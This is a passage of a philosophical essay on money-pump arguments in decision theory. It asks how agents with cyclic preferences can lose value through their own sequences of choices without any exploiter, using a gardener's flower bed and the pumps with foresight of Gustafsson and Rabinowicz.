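# Money pumps without an exploiter: how an agent can lose value through its own sequence of choices

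## Preferences, decision trees and the standard money pump

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes. In this field, a money pump is a series of choices, each allowed or required by the agent's preferences, that ends with the agent paying for something it could have kept for free. In the usual version, a trader designs the offers and keeps the payment. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational. Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses them to defend expected utility theory, which says that a rational agent ranks its options by the average utility of their possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

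A money pump may not need a trader, because an agent's own habits and circumstances can lead it through the same series of choices. The term "self-pumping" refers to a loss of this kind, which no one designed or profits from. Self-pumping is an example of what Andreou (2025), in *Dynamic Choice*, calls a dynamic choice problem, in which every choice in a series looks well suited to a person's concerns but the series as a whole serves those concerns badly.

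### Preferences, gaps and cycles

Preference is a comparative attitude. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, an agent who prefers A to B takes A to be the more desirable of the two, or the more worth choosing. Gustafsson defines the finer distinctions from a single relation. Write X ≿ Y when the agent likes X at least as well as Y. Then:

- X ≻ Y (strict preference) means that X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not.
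- X ∼ Y (indifference) means that both hold.
- X ∥ Y (a preferential gap) means that neither holds.

An agent whose preferences contain at least one gap has incomplete preferences.

Indifference and gaps are easy to confuse, since in both cases the agent prefers neither option. Gustafsson points out that relabelling every indifference in an ordinary set of preferences as a gap would make no practical difference, so he tells the two apart by making one option slightly worse. A souring of A, written A−, is A made worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise unchanged.

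Someone choosing between an apple and an orange might be indifferent or have a preferential gap. If she is indifferent, a bruise on the apple is enough to make her prefer the orange. If she has a gap, she prefers the sound apple to the bruised one but cannot rank either apple against the orange (A ≻ A− ∥ B ∥ A). Gustafsson mentions a weightier case from Sartre, a choice between caring for one's mother and fighting for one's country, where it is even harder to believe that a slightly worse bunk in the barracks would decide the matter. Because an agent with a gap can reasonably choose either option, the simplest pump built on gaps is non-forcing, meaning that the agent may go along with it but need not.

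Cyclic preferences have a different fault. The agent ranks every pair of options, but the rankings form a loop: it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, or follows some longer loop. (Strict preference as defined above rules out a loop of two, so a cycle needs at least three options.) Such preferences can easily arise, even when there is a decent reason for each one. Gustafsson's example is a cup of coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar. The drinker cannot taste a difference of one lump, and when she tastes no difference she prefers less sugar, to limit her intake. So she prefers one lump (A) to two (B), and two to three (C). But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because she has a sweet tooth.

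An agent that gave every option X a number u(X) and always preferred the option with the larger number could have neither cycles nor gaps in its preferences. No three numbers satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), and any two numbers can be compared. Defenders of expected utility theory therefore have to argue against both.

### The standard pump

Suppose the coffee drinker holds the one-lump cup, A. A trader offers her the three-lump cup, C, in exchange, and she accepts because C is noticeably sweeter. He then offers her B for C. She accepts again, because she cannot taste the difference and B has less sugar. Finally, he offers her A in exchange for B and a few pence. She prefers A to B, so she pays. She now has A−, the cup she started with and less money, when she could have kept A by refusing to trade.

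The last step works only if she prefers A to B by enough that she would still prefer A after making some small payment (A ≻ A− ≻ B). Gustafsson treats this as a requirement of rationality. For agents who care only about indivisible things, such as whole units of the smallest coin, there may be no payment small enough. He answers this worry by replacing the certain payment with a chance of having to pay.

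Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first example in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955), and credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. A cynical department head offers a Mr. S. a choice of three jobs: a full professorship at $5,000 (a), an associate professorship at $5,500 (b) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (c). Mr. S. prefers a to b because the prestige outweighs a small difference in salary, and b to c for the same reason. He prefers c to a because a difference of $1,000 is enough to outweigh rank. The department head charges Mr. S. $25 to switch from c to b, then another $25 to switch from b to a. He then points out that Mr. S. prefers c to a, and offers to arrange that switch too.

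The story stops there, with Mr. S. $50 poorer and not yet back where he began. Davidson and colleagues' complaint was somewhat different from the one later writers drew from them. They held that a rational choice selects an option to which the agent prefers no other. Mr. S. has no such option, because he always prefers another job to the one he takes. Gustafsson doubts that Davidson and colleagues meant to show Mr. S. paying for what he could have kept for free. He traces the term "money pump" to a 1965 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips.

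The idea of an exploiter is older still. In *Truth and probability*, written in 1926, Ramsey (1931) warned that a person whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability could fall victim to "a cunning bettor" and lose no matter what happened. Rabinowicz, in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, treats Ramsey's remark as the classic statement of this style of argument.

Rabinowicz also gives a version of the pump in which the agent pays a small amount ε at each of the three exchanges. For that version to work, the accumulating payments must never reverse a preference along the way. With the letters used here, the agent must have

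A ≺ C − ε ≺ B − 2ε ≺ A − 3ε,

where ≺ means that the agent prefers the option on the right. Each step up the chain is an improvement by the agent's own lights, and the last item is the first item minus three payments.

### A gardener and a flower bed

That chain does not involve a trader. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) describes the threat of being fleeced as a dramatic device that illustrates a supposed flaw in the preferences but is not itself the flaw. We can therefore consider a case without a trader.

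A gardener can put a flower bed in any of three positions. She prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and she will spend an hour moving the bed to any position she prefers to its current one. The bed starts at A. She prefers C to A, so she spends an hour moving it to C. She then spends a second hour moving it to B, which she prefers to C, and a third moving it to A, which she prefers to B. The bed is back where it started, and she has lost three hours without anyone else gaining from it.

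A sensible person might come to have such preferences if she cares about sun, the view from the house, and soil, and prefers whichever position is better on two of the three. A has the most sun, then B, then C. B has the best view, then C, then A. C has the best soil, then A, then B. She therefore prefers A to B for its sun and soil, B to C for its sun and view, and C to A for its view and soil. Gustafsson notes that preferences based on several criteria can go in a circle in this way, and that majority voting can do so for the same reason, with voters in place of criteria.

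Her situation can be drawn as a decision tree, a map of the choices she will or may face. Each point of choice is a node. At the first node she can leave the bed at A or move it to C. If she moves it, she reaches a second node, where she can stop or go on to B, and from there a third, where she can stop or go on to A. Suppose the planting season ends after that. A plan specifies what to choose at every node that she can reach by following it. "Leave the bed alone" is a complete plan, because following it never takes her past the first node. "Move it to C, then stop" has to cover two nodes. She has four plans in all:

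| Plan | Final position of the bed | Hours spent |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the bed alone | A | 0 |
| Move once, then stop | C | 1 |
| Move twice, then stop | B | 2 |
| Move three times | A | 3 |

A plan is dominated if the agent prefers the outcome of some other plan that was available at the start. Moving three times is dominated, since she would rather have the bed at A and keep her three hours. But her preferences run in a circle, as Mr. S.'s do, so by this definition every other plan in the table is dominated too. She prefers C with one hour lost to A with none lost, B with two lost to C with one, and A with three lost to B with two.

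The last row is nevertheless especially bad, because its outcome is a souring of the outcome in the first row, with the same bed in the same place and three hours fewer. Gustafsson discusses a rule of choice that excludes an option if the agent prefers some rival to it and also prefers that rival to everything the option itself beats. A with three hours lost beats only B with two hours lost, and A with no hours lost beats them both, so the rule excludes moving three times but none of the other three plans. The complaint against the gardener should therefore be that she spent three hours to get what she already had, not that she failed to get the outcome she likes best, since there isn't one.

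The hours count as a loss only because the gardener would rather have them. If she enjoyed digging for its own sake, she might lose nothing by spending an afternoon moving the bed around and back. Gustafsson makes the same point about money, saying that an agent who does not care about having more of it does nothing irrational by giving it away. The amount of work the gardener will do for each move is also a natural measure of how much she wants it. Davidson and colleagues suggest that an economist might take a man's willingness to work longer for one thing than for another as conclusive evidence that he prefers the first.

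The example also depends on her not changing her mind. If she liked C in March but had gone off it by April, moving the bed again would be an ordinary response to a new taste, and her preferences at any one time might contain no circle. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues preferred to treat a preference as a disposition that lasts over a period, and particular choices as evidence of it. They would have reconsidered their verdict on Mr. S. if they had learned that he revised his ranking of a and c after his first two choices. Gustafsson holds preferences constant through the whole tree. The preferences of the gardener and of every agent discussed below also stay fixed unless stated otherwise.

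### Four ways of choosing

Preferences alone do not determine what the gardener will do, because she can apply them in more than one way when she knows more choices are coming. Gustafsson requires the agent to understand the whole decision problem in advance, since an agent can lose out to someone who knows more without being irrational.

A myopic chooser treats each choice as if it were the only one she would ever make. The gardener, as described so far, is myopic. She compares the bed's present position with the next one, moves the bed, and then repeats the process twice.

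A naive chooser picks a plan with an acceptable outcome from all those available and starts on it without asking whether she will later abandon it. She might aim for B at two hours, which the rule above allows. When the bed is at B, she reconsiders the remaining options, finds that she prefers A at three hours, and keeps digging.

The sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices and takes them into account now. She foresees that she would not leave the bed at B, and she judges the move from C to B accordingly. Reasoning from the last node back to the first in this way is called backward induction.

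*Money-Pump Arguments* defines a resolute chooser as one who keeps to a plan she has adopted even where she would choose otherwise without it. If she decided over the winter to move the bed to C and leave it there, she leaves it there, even though without the plan she would spend another hour moving it to B.

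## What changes when no one profits from the loss

The department head gains exactly what Mr. S. loses, but nobody gains the three hours the gardener lost. To tell whether the department head's gain is what makes Mr. S.'s story damning, we need to distinguish exploitation, following a dominated plan, forgoing a benefit, and regret, which are easy to confuse.

Exploitation needs a second party who gains at the agent's expense, but an agent can follow a dominated plan alone, as the gardener did when she moved the bed three times. An agent can also be exploited without following a dominated plan. A householder whose kitchen is flooding on a Sunday night may pay three times the usual rate to the only plumber who answers. The plumber exploits her, in the everyday sense, but she has no better plan, since refusing would ruin her floor.

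A shopper who doesn't bother to claim a £10 rebate forgoes a benefit. If she would rather have the £10 than the minute it takes to claim it, her plan is dominated too, but she ends the day no poorer than she began it. The gardener ended up worse off than when she started, so her loss counts as self-pumping and the shopper's does not.

Regret can follow a good decision. A walker who leaves her umbrella at home because the forecast chance of rain is one in twenty may get soaked and wish she had brought it, even though leaving it was sensible. Regret is an especially poor guide for someone with cyclic preferences. All of the gardener's plans are dominated, so she will have something to regret whatever she does with the bed.

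### What the trader does

Apart from collecting the money, the trader does some work in the argument, and something else has to do that work if he leaves.

The exploiter fixes the order of the offers. The coffee drinker prefers A to B, so she would refuse B while holding A, and he has to make his offers in the order that leads her round the cycle. But in a cycle of three, each option has exactly one rival that the agent prefers to it. An agent that looks over its options and switches whenever it finds a better one will therefore follow that order by itself, as the gardener did when searching for a better spot.

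The order can also come from small effects adding up. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz discusses an old example about a lawn. Walking across it saves time, and one more crossing never makes a visible difference, but many crossings do damage that outweighs the time saved. So one more crossing is always an improvement, yet the untouched lawn is better than the trampled one. Suppose the owner does all the walking herself and eventually returfs the lawn. If returfing takes longer than the shortcuts saved, she ends up with the lawn she started with and less time. Nobody had to arrange the crossings in order, because the hundredth can only come after the ninety-ninth.

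The trader may also persist after a refusal. In the standard pump the offers stop as soon as the agent refuses one, so an agent with foresight can escape. Rabinowicz imagines an exploiter who repeats the offer at the next stage, for a fixed number of stages. Suppose the agent expects to accept at each of the m stages still to come. If it accepts now, it will make m + 1 more trades, and if it refuses, it will make m. The extra trade takes it one step further round the circle, and it prefers the result of each step to what it had before, even after the payment. So it accepts now, and the same reasoning applies at every stage. *A Deluxe Money Pump* (Dougherty 2014) uses the example of an ice-cream seller whose customer cannot be sure of keeping her vanilla by refusing the first trade, because she might accept a later one.

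Ordinary surroundings are often persistent in Rabinowicz's sense, meaning that later offers don't depend on whether the agent took the earlier ones. If the gardener declines to move the bed on Saturday, the empty patch of ground is still there on Sunday, whereas a trader would have to decide to come back. But ordinary surroundings may lack a definite last stage, which an agent needs to start reasoning backward. A deadline, such as the end of the planting season, can provide one. Seasons can also break a pump. If position C floods every October, the gardener can't move the bed there that month, so she can't complete the loop.

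The trader's offers also give the agent something to walk away from, which matters because Gustafsson's main premise, the Principle of Unexploitability, refers to walking away. Suppose that X− is a souring of X, that the agent prefers X to X−, and that it knows what decision problem it faces. One available plan leads to X and is the only plan that amounts to walking away from all of an exploiter's offers. Another available plan leads to X−. According to the principle, a rational agent does not follow the plan that leads to X−.

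Read literally, the principle does not apply to the gardener, because there is no exploiter to walk away from. But Gustafsson also puts the idea more simply, as the claim that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what you could have kept for free. That version requires only that the agent have a plan that leaves things as they are. The gardener has one, though in other cases leaving things alone may have its own drawbacks. Some agents have no such plan. For example, a tenant whose lease has run out must go somewhere, and no option lets her keep the flat.

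The condition about knowledge still applies without a trader. If the gardener thought at each move that she would never consider another move, her lost hours would be evidence of poor foresight, and we could not yet blame her preferences.

### Why Gustafsson insists on the exploiter

One could drop the exploiter and say that ending up with X− is irrational whenever X was available. Gustafsson grants that this principle would make money pumps much easier to build, but he rejects it because some agents would then count as irrational even though nothing is wrong with their preferences.

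His example is the Infinite Money Pump. An agent prefers more money to less. A trader offers her a pound, then another, without end (the amounts are illustrative). After any trade she can stop and keep what she has. If she never stops, she has to give it all back and pay a pound as well, which is worse than stopping after any number of trades. But if she stops after n trades, she has £n, and stopping one trade later would have left her with £(n + 1). Every plan is therefore dominated, and she must forgo a sure gain whatever she does.

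The trouble comes from having infinitely many options and doesn't require a series of choices. If someone promises to pay you any whole number of pounds you name, you could always have got more by naming a larger number.

Gustafsson then argues that this agent, unlike one with cyclic preferences, never has to pay for nothing. If rationality required her to accept every offer, she would foresee at the first one that she would accept the rest and end up a pound poorer. Keeping what she has is better than that, so she should refuse the first offer, which contradicts the assumption that she must accept them all.

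This leaves open whether accepting every offer is permissible but not required. To exclude that too, he uses a more cautious rule called preventative backward induction. It forbids choosing an option that could rationally lead to a worse outcome than any the alternative could rationally lead to. If accepting every offer were permissible, accepting the first offer could rationally lead to losing a pound, while refusing it could not. The rule would then forbid accepting the first offer, so accepting all of them cannot be permissible.

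Gustafsson only sketches what she should do, which is to walk away at the start with what she has. If she planned to stop after a thousand trades, she would have no good reason to stop when the thousandth came, because the next pound would look as good as all the others. But she can't take the first exit in every problem like this. In a second version, the trader first offers to go away if she pays him a little less than the final penalty, so anyone who always took the first exit would pay him for nothing.

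The trader matters less to this reply than he seems to. The agent with ordinary preferences escapes the charge because she can keep what she had at the start. She would also escape it under a rule that doesn't mention a trader, which forbids ending with a souring of what you would have had by declining every change. The gardener would still violate that rule.

We could also limit the charge to finite decision trees, since nobody will move a flower bed infinitely often. In a finite tree, an agent whose preferences fit expected utility theory always has at least one undominated plan, and backward induction will lead it to follow one. So Gustafsson's objection no longer applies. But if the charge is only that the gardener follows a dominated plan, it would hold whatever she did, because her preferences are cyclic. The series of choices would add nothing to the case against her, since we could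 make the same complaint by offering her all three positions at once.

We can avoid this by narrowing the charge to say that, in a finite tree, an agent should not end up with X− when X was available. Some plan always avoids that fault. Even the gardener could have left the bed alone or stopped after one or two moves. In the Infinite Money Pump no plan avoids it, and we can hardly blame someone for a result she could not have prevented. I think limiting the charge to finite trees answers Gustafsson, as long as the fault is ending up with the same thing at a loss, not merely with something less preferred.

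### A scheme that fails the trader

Another of Gustafsson's examples, the Three-Way Money Pump, separates the trader's profit from the agent's loss. It needs preferences in which a small cost never breaks the circle:

A ≻ A− ≻ B ≻ B− ≻ C ≻ C− ≻ A.

Suppose the gardener buys a ready-made bed, and the carrier will set it down in whichever position she chooses. After that, she can move it once, in one direction only, and the move takes an hour's work.

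| Carrier sets it down at | Move open to her | Result | How to get the same position for free |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | to A | A− | Name A and leave it there |
| C | to B | B− | Name B and leave it there |
| A | to C | C− | Name C and leave it there |

She prefers the result of the move in every row, so she will make it, and knowing this in advance does not help her. Whatever she tells the carrier, she will spend an hour getting a position she could have had without spending that time.

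Gustafsson explains why this is no use to a trader. If the agent starts with A, the trader can't predict her first choice, and he may have to give her B or C to collect his fee. She may even end up with C−, which she prefers to the A she began with. Gustafsson thinks this also makes her look less irrational, since A− is the only outcome in which she has paid for something she could have kept.

But the gardener has still lost an hour, whatever the trader's difficulties. This is not strictly self-pumping, because she had no bed before the carrier came and so has not spent the hour on something she could have kept. It is still a waste by her own standards, and the narrower charge about finite trees covers it.

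### Irrational, or only expensive

To conclude from a possible loss that the preferences behind it are irrational, Gustafsson needs another premise, the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability. Under this principle, if a combination of preferences would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in even one possible situation, then a requirement of rationality rules out that combination in every situation. The idea is that whether you are rational should not depend on which situations you happen to face.

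Given this principle, one possible pump is enough, however rarely pumps occur. It does not matter that the gardener has never met a trader, because she could meet one. Gustafsson says he is not trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. Anyone who accepts his premises can conclude that the gardener's preferences are irrational without considering self-pumping.

Rabinowicz agrees that agents with foresight can be pumped, but denies that this alone proves them irrational, because a well-grounded attitude can have bad consequences. In his example, a woman has reason to fear that brainwashing will leave her too sceptical about some claim, H. She now thinks there is a one in five chance that she will assign H a probability of 1/2 tomorrow, and that if she does, the right probability will be 3/4.

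A bookmaker sells her two bets at prices she considers fair. The first costs 1 unit and pays 5 if her probability for H becomes 1/2 tomorrow. The second costs 15 and pays 20 if H is true, with a refund if her probability doesn't become 1/2. If it does, he buys the second bet back for 10, which she will by then consider fair, so she makes 4 on the first bet and loses 5 on the second. If it doesn't, she loses only the price of the first bet. Either way she loses 1 unit, even though she was right to distrust her future opinion. Foresight doesn't save her if the bookmaker adds a small bonus to each bet and will make tomorrow's offer whatever she does today.

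Rabinowicz acknowledges a limit to the comparison: the woman expects her judgement to get worse, while an agent with cyclic preferences expects them to stay the same. The example therefore shows that vulnerability to a sure loss is not enough to show that cyclic preferences are irrational, but it does not show that they are rational.

The philosopher Isaac Levi, whose view Rabinowicz discusses, compares the loss to a tax. The agent never chooses an option that is worse than another open to it at that moment. The whole sequence is worse than another sequence, but an agent that can't control its later choices can't choose a whole sequence. Rabinowicz replies that we can suppose the agent has that control and still decides one choice at a time. He concludes that pump arguments support conditional advice to avoid cyclic preferences if you want to be able to decide things one at a time without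 such losses. Deciding everything together can have drawbacks too, and he agrees with Levi that it is unreasonable to avoid the tax no matter how large those drawbacks are.

The same kind of loss can occur when nobody has cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz describes a couple who own things jointly but make decisions separately. Suppose the wife prefers C to A and A to B, and the husband prefers B to C. A trader can sell her C for A, sell him B for C, and then sell her A for B, collecting a payment each time. If the options are positions for a flower bed and there is no trader, the couple may not return to A. She will move the bed to C, he will move it to B, and she will move it straight back to C. They still lose hours of work, so wasted work alone is not evidence that anyone's preferences are cyclic.

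The claim that cyclic preferences are harmful depends on how often these losses occur, but the claim that they are irrational does not. A trader who found the gardener would have a reason to keep coming back for as long as she paid. Without a trader, the season and her patience limit the losses, but they can begin without anyone finding her. If she moves the bed full circle twice a year, she loses six hours annually. Changing her preferences, or planning the whole garden at once, is worthwhile only if it is less of a burden than those six hours of work.

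## Choosers who look ahead

The gardener could try looking ahead before she changes her preferences or plans the whole garden at once. But *Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz, 2000) describes a pump that works even on an agent who sees the whole series of offers coming. The common view had been that no such pump was possible, and Rabinowicz had argued for that view himself. Philosophers have since found simpler pumps of this kind, and the gardener can run into one without meeting a trader.

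### Backward through the standard pump

In the coffee drinker's pump, the trader offers C for A, then B for C, then A− for B, and he goes away as soon as she refuses. Suppose she knows all this in advance. Suppose also that she prefers C to A−, as we would expect of someone who prefers C to A. A sophisticated chooser starts with the last offer:

1. At the third node she would hold B and could swap it for A−. She prefers A−, so she would accept.
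2. At the second node she would hold C. Accepting would give her B, but she would then swap B for A−. Her real choice is between A− and C, and she prefers C, so she would refuse.
3. At the first node she holds A. If she accepts, she will refuse the next offer and end up with C. If she refuses, she keeps A. She prefers C, so she accepts.

She makes one trade, ends up with the three-lump cup and pays nothing. The gardener, who spends an hour on every move, would reason the same way and stop after moving the bed to C. She would spend an hour, but she prefers C to A even after counting it, so this is not self-pumping.

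Rabinowicz explains why no pump of this form can catch a sophisticated chooser, however many options the circle contains. Such a chooser knows where accepting the first offer will lead, so she accepts it only if she prefers that outcome to what she has. Even if she preferred A− to C, she would foresee that accepting the first offer led to A−, so she would refuse it and keep A.

In step 1 she compares A− only with B and ignores that she once held A. This follows the principle Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, under which what is rational at a node depends only on what the agent can still reach from it. Backward induction needs this principle, which some defenders of resolute choice reject.

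A naive coffee drinker pays, as the naive gardener did. Her rule, which the gardener also follows, excludes A− at the start, when she could still keep A, but allows it once she holds B and can no longer get A for free.

### Offers that come back

Rabinowicz imagines a persistent trader who repeats any offer the sophisticated coffee drinker refuses, so she can't escape him. If he makes three offers in all, what she ends up with depends only on how many she accepts.

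| Trades made | Final holding |
|---|---|
| None | A |
| One | C |
| Two | B |
| Three | A− |

At the last stage she will accept whatever he offers, because she prefers it to what she holds and no more offers will follow. At the second stage, if she holds C, accepting leads to A− and refusing leads to B, so she accepts. If she still holds A, accepting leads to B and refusing leads to C, so she also accepts. At the first stage, accepting leads to three trades and A−, while refusing leads to two trades and B. She prefers A− to B, so she accepts all three offers and ends up paying for the cup she started with.

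She never gets to choose between A and A−, the one comparison that would stop her. A sensible way of choosing from the full set of options would not help her, because she only ever faces two outcomes at a time. Rabinowicz calls a cycle "benign" if the agent could make a justified choice from all the options together, and "vicious" if she could not. His pump works on both kinds of cycle.

This argument has a weak point. According to backward induction, refusing the first offer is irrational. To work out where a refusal would lead, the coffee drinker has to assume that she would still choose well at the next two stages after doing something irrational. She might reasonably doubt that. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz point out in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020) that irrational actions might become a bad habit.

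Gustafsson shows how such doubts can block the pump. Suppose she expects that if she accepted the first offer, she would foolishly refuse the other two and be left with C, but that if she refused it, she would choose sensibly afterwards and get B. She prefers B to C, so she should refuse. Accepting would therefore be irrational, and the foolishness she predicted would only follow that irrational choice. Her expectations are consistent with her being rational at every point she actually reaches, and she never pays.

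Rabinowicz suggested that in a short pump a confident agent could dismiss an earlier lapse as an isolated mistake. Dougherty replies that this protects the argument only for agents who start out confident, and that someone who had refused twice in a row would have reason to suspect a lasting tendency. He also says Rabinowicz was wrong to claim that only the last node can be reached only through an irrational move. The passage he quotes is about the standard pump, where the claim is correct. It would be false of the pump with repeated offers, and Dougherty's worry about that pump stands.

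Dougherty's own solution avoids backward induction. His ice-cream customer, Jones, starts with a pint of each flavour. She prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. The seller offers her one swap for each of these preferences, with a small charge on the first. She prefers to make each swap, whatever she does about the other two, so she makes all three and ends up with one pint of each flavour and less money.

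The argument requires goods that come in units, and a customer whose preference between two flavours doesn't depend on how much of each she already has. It also requires that her decision about one swap doesn't affect her decisions about the others. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz doubt that we can assume this, because an irrational choice now could make her less rational later.

### Paying before anything happens

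Another way to answer the objection is to find a pump in which the agent never has to trust herself after a mistake. Rabinowicz had already described a kind of problem that makes this possible in *Grappling With the Centipede*. He called it BI-terminating, meaning that at every node backward induction recommends ending the series. To defend backward induction's recommendations in such a problem, we need only assume that the agent chooses rationally at the nodes she can reach by rational moves, and that at any such node she trusts herself to choose rationally at the others.

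Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, used this idea to construct a problem in which the agent defeats her own purposes. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe it as follows. Let A+ be A plus some money, and suppose the agent prefers A+ to A, A to B, B to C, and C to A+. She starts with A and can swap it for B, then B for C, then C for A+. The series ends if she refuses a swap.

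At the last node she would keep C. At the node before that, she would therefore be choosing between B and C, and she would keep B. So at the first node she is choosing between A and B, and she keeps A. If she had made all three swaps, she would have ended up with A and the extra money.

Like the shopper who ignores her rebate, this agent forgoes a benefit but ends up no poorer than she began. Rabinowicz thought at the time that a scheme to take money from an agent with cyclic preferences could not be BI-terminating. In 2020, he and Gustafsson published a counterexample, the Upfront Money Pump.

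In this pump the agent starts with A, and the trader makes up to three offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one. He first offers to let her keep A for a small payment, which would leave her with A−. If she refuses, he offers B for A, and if she refuses that too, he offers C for A.

Backward induction starts at the third offer, where she would accept C because she prefers it to A. At the second offer she would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would accept B. At the first offer she is therefore choosing between A− and B. She prefers A−, so she accepts it and pays to keep what she already had.

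Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can reach the same result without assuming that she trusts herself after an irrational move. They do so by contradiction:

1. Suppose it is rational to refuse the first offer. Then she can reach the second offer without having made a mistake, so she still chooses rationally there.
2. Suppose it is also rational to refuse the second offer. Then she can reach the third without a mistake, and she would take C.
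3. At the second offer she can foresee this. Refusing would get her C, but accepting would get her B, which she prefers. So refusing is irrational, which contradicts step 2.
4. She would therefore accept B at the second offer. At the first offer she can foresee this too, so refusing would get her B, but accepting would get her A−, which she prefers. So refusing is irrational, which contradicts step 1.

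The only remaining move is to pay. If she expects to take B after refusing, paying is sensible because she prefers A− to B, so she still has a rational move.

No such proof works for the pump with repeated offers, because it would have to show that accepting the first offer leads to A−. We can't show that if accepting might itself be irrational and followed by bad choices.

The same design works for a circle of any length, and the loss can be very large. Suppose one cent is never enough to reverse a preference between neighbours in the circle. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz have the trader begin by offering A for $1,000,000.02. If she refuses, he offers B for one cent less, then C for another cent less, and so on round the circle, until the last offer is C for one cent. By the same reasoning as before, she accepts the first offer. But because the price falls only a cent at a time, he needs more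 than a hundred million offers in reserve, and such a sequence is unlikely to arise in ordinary circumstances.

One objection is that she could not have kept A for free, because she could not make her future self turn down C. Gustafsson accepts that her first choice is rational, given her preferences. He criticizes the preferences themselves, because their circular structure prevents her from keeping A.

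She might also escape by describing the outcomes more finely. Perhaps she prefers A− to B, but prefers B to "A−, when I could have had A". Gustafsson replies that if we could redescribe outcomes without limit, no series of choices would count as evidence against any preferences. He would distinguish two outcomes only if a rational agent could care about the difference, and he argues that it would be irrational for her to care, for its own sake, about having missed a free A.

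### The gardener's year

In the Upfront Money Pump, the trader's only role is to put three opportunities in a certain order, and the same order could arise in a garden without one. Suppose the bed stands at A, and the gardener can now move it without losing anything. Her preferences still run in a circle, and she would rather have the bed at A and lose an hour than have it at B.

| Season | What she can do | If she doesn't |
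|---|---|---|
| Winter | Spend an hour fixing the bed at A for good | It stays at A and remains movable |
| Spring | Move it to B, where it takes root for good | It stays at A and remains movable |
| Autumn | Move it to C | It stays at A |

She knows that in autumn she would move the bed to C, since she prefers C to A. So in spring she would be choosing between B now and C later, and she would move it to B. That means her choice in winter is between A with an hour lost and B, and she fixes the bed at A.

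This is self-pumping in the strict sense. The bed is at A, where it would have stayed if she had done nothing all year, and she has lost an hour that nobody gained. She gave up the hour to bind herself against her own later choices. People usually give something up to bind themselves when they expect their preferences to change, but hers remain the same all year. She would not need to give up the hour if she could resolve to leave the bed alone and trust herself to do so.

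She never moves the bed, so an observer looking for someone who keeps returning to earlier choices would not notice her. He would see her spend an hour fixing the bed where it already stood. He would have to know what she expected to do in spring and autumn to realise that her preferences were cyclic.

A myopic gardener would do better here. In winter she sees no point in spending an hour on a bed that is already at A. In spring she leaves it there because she prefers A to B, and in autumn she moves it to C without losing an hour. A naive gardener would not spend the hour either. She might aim for A, B or C, each of which she can reach without losing an hour, but she would never aim for A with an hour lost. This reverses the standard pump, which takes money from myopic and naive choosers but not from sophisticated ones.

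The order of the options also matters. Suppose the bed could go to C in spring, where it would take root, and to B in autumn. In autumn she would leave it at A, since she prefers A to B. In spring she would move it to C, since she prefers C to A. In winter her choice would then be between A with an hour lost and C, so she would keep her hour and end up with C. Without a trader to choose the order, she loses something only if the options happen to come in an order that makes her lose.

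Her loss also has an upper limit, because she will give up no more to bind herself than the amount by which she prefers A to B. If fixing the bed took three days, she might well skip it and settle for B when spring came.

### Refusing to aim for a bad result

The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed a rule called self-regulation that would keep the gardener from losing the hour. Roughly as Gustafsson states it, the rule is to avoid, if possible, any step that could rationally lead to an outcome you would not choose if you could pick directly among the outcomes of all your available plans. If the gardener could pick directly among all the year's possible outcomes, she would never choose A with an hour lost, because A with no hours lost is also among them. So she does nothing in winter and moves the bed to B in spring.

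Gustafsson's main reply is that the proof by contradiction still applies to her, because by refusing to pay she gets B, when she would rather have A and lose an hour. Ahmed answers that even if this makes her irrational, she still avoids the loss. Gustafsson considers that irrelevant to his question, which is whether rationality forbids cyclic preferences. But Ahmed's answer is a good one for someone who mainly wants to stop losing hours, and self-regulation does prevent the loss in this garden.

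It doesn't work everywhere. Gustafsson has another pump for agents who follow the rule, which we can also turn into a gardening problem. Suppose a carrier will set a new bed down at A, B or C, chosen by lot with equal chances. Before he comes, the gardener can spend one hour preparing the ground so that the bed can't be moved. If she doesn't, she can spend two hours after it arrives moving it one step round her circle, from A to C, from B to A, or from C to B. We must assume that losing even two hours would not reverse any of her preferences.

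Wherever the bed lands, she will want to move it. She therefore faces equal chances of A, B and C whether or not she prepares the ground. She loses two hours if she doesn't prepare it and one if she does, so preparing it is clearly better. In a direct choice she would reject both prospects, because she could have the same chances with no hours lost by neither preparing the ground nor moving the bed. But self-regulation forbids only prospects she can avoid, and she can't avoid both, so she prepares the ground and loses an hour.

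### Paying not to find out

All the agents so far have had cyclic preferences. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) applies the same method to agents whose preferences at any one time have no cycles or gaps. An ambiguity-averse agent prefers bets with known chances to bets with unknown ones. For example, a patient might prefer a treatment with a well-established 50% chance of success to either of two new treatments, even though she knows exactly one of the new ones would cure her.

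The argument is easiest to follow with two urns of red and black balls. Exactly half the balls in the known urn are red, while the proportion in the mystery urn could be anything. Someone will draw one ball from each urn. Each ticket names an urn and a colour, and pays $100 if the ball drawn from that urn is that colour. The agent prefers known-red to mystery-red, and known-black to mystery-black.

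Suppose she will learn whether the two balls match. If they do, the two red tickets pay out together, as do the two black tickets, so she will be indifferent between tickets of the same color. If they don't, mystery-red pays exactly when known-black does, and mystery-black exactly when known-red does. She may or may not then still prefer known-red to mystery-red.

If she doesn't, neither piece of news would leave her preferring known-red to mystery-red, although she does now. If she does, she must also prefer mystery-black to known-black, because mystery-black then pays out in the same cases as known-red, and known-black in the same cases as mystery-red. Neither piece of news would then leave her preferring known-black to mystery-black, although she does now. So she can predict that she will lose one of her two current preferences whatever she learns.

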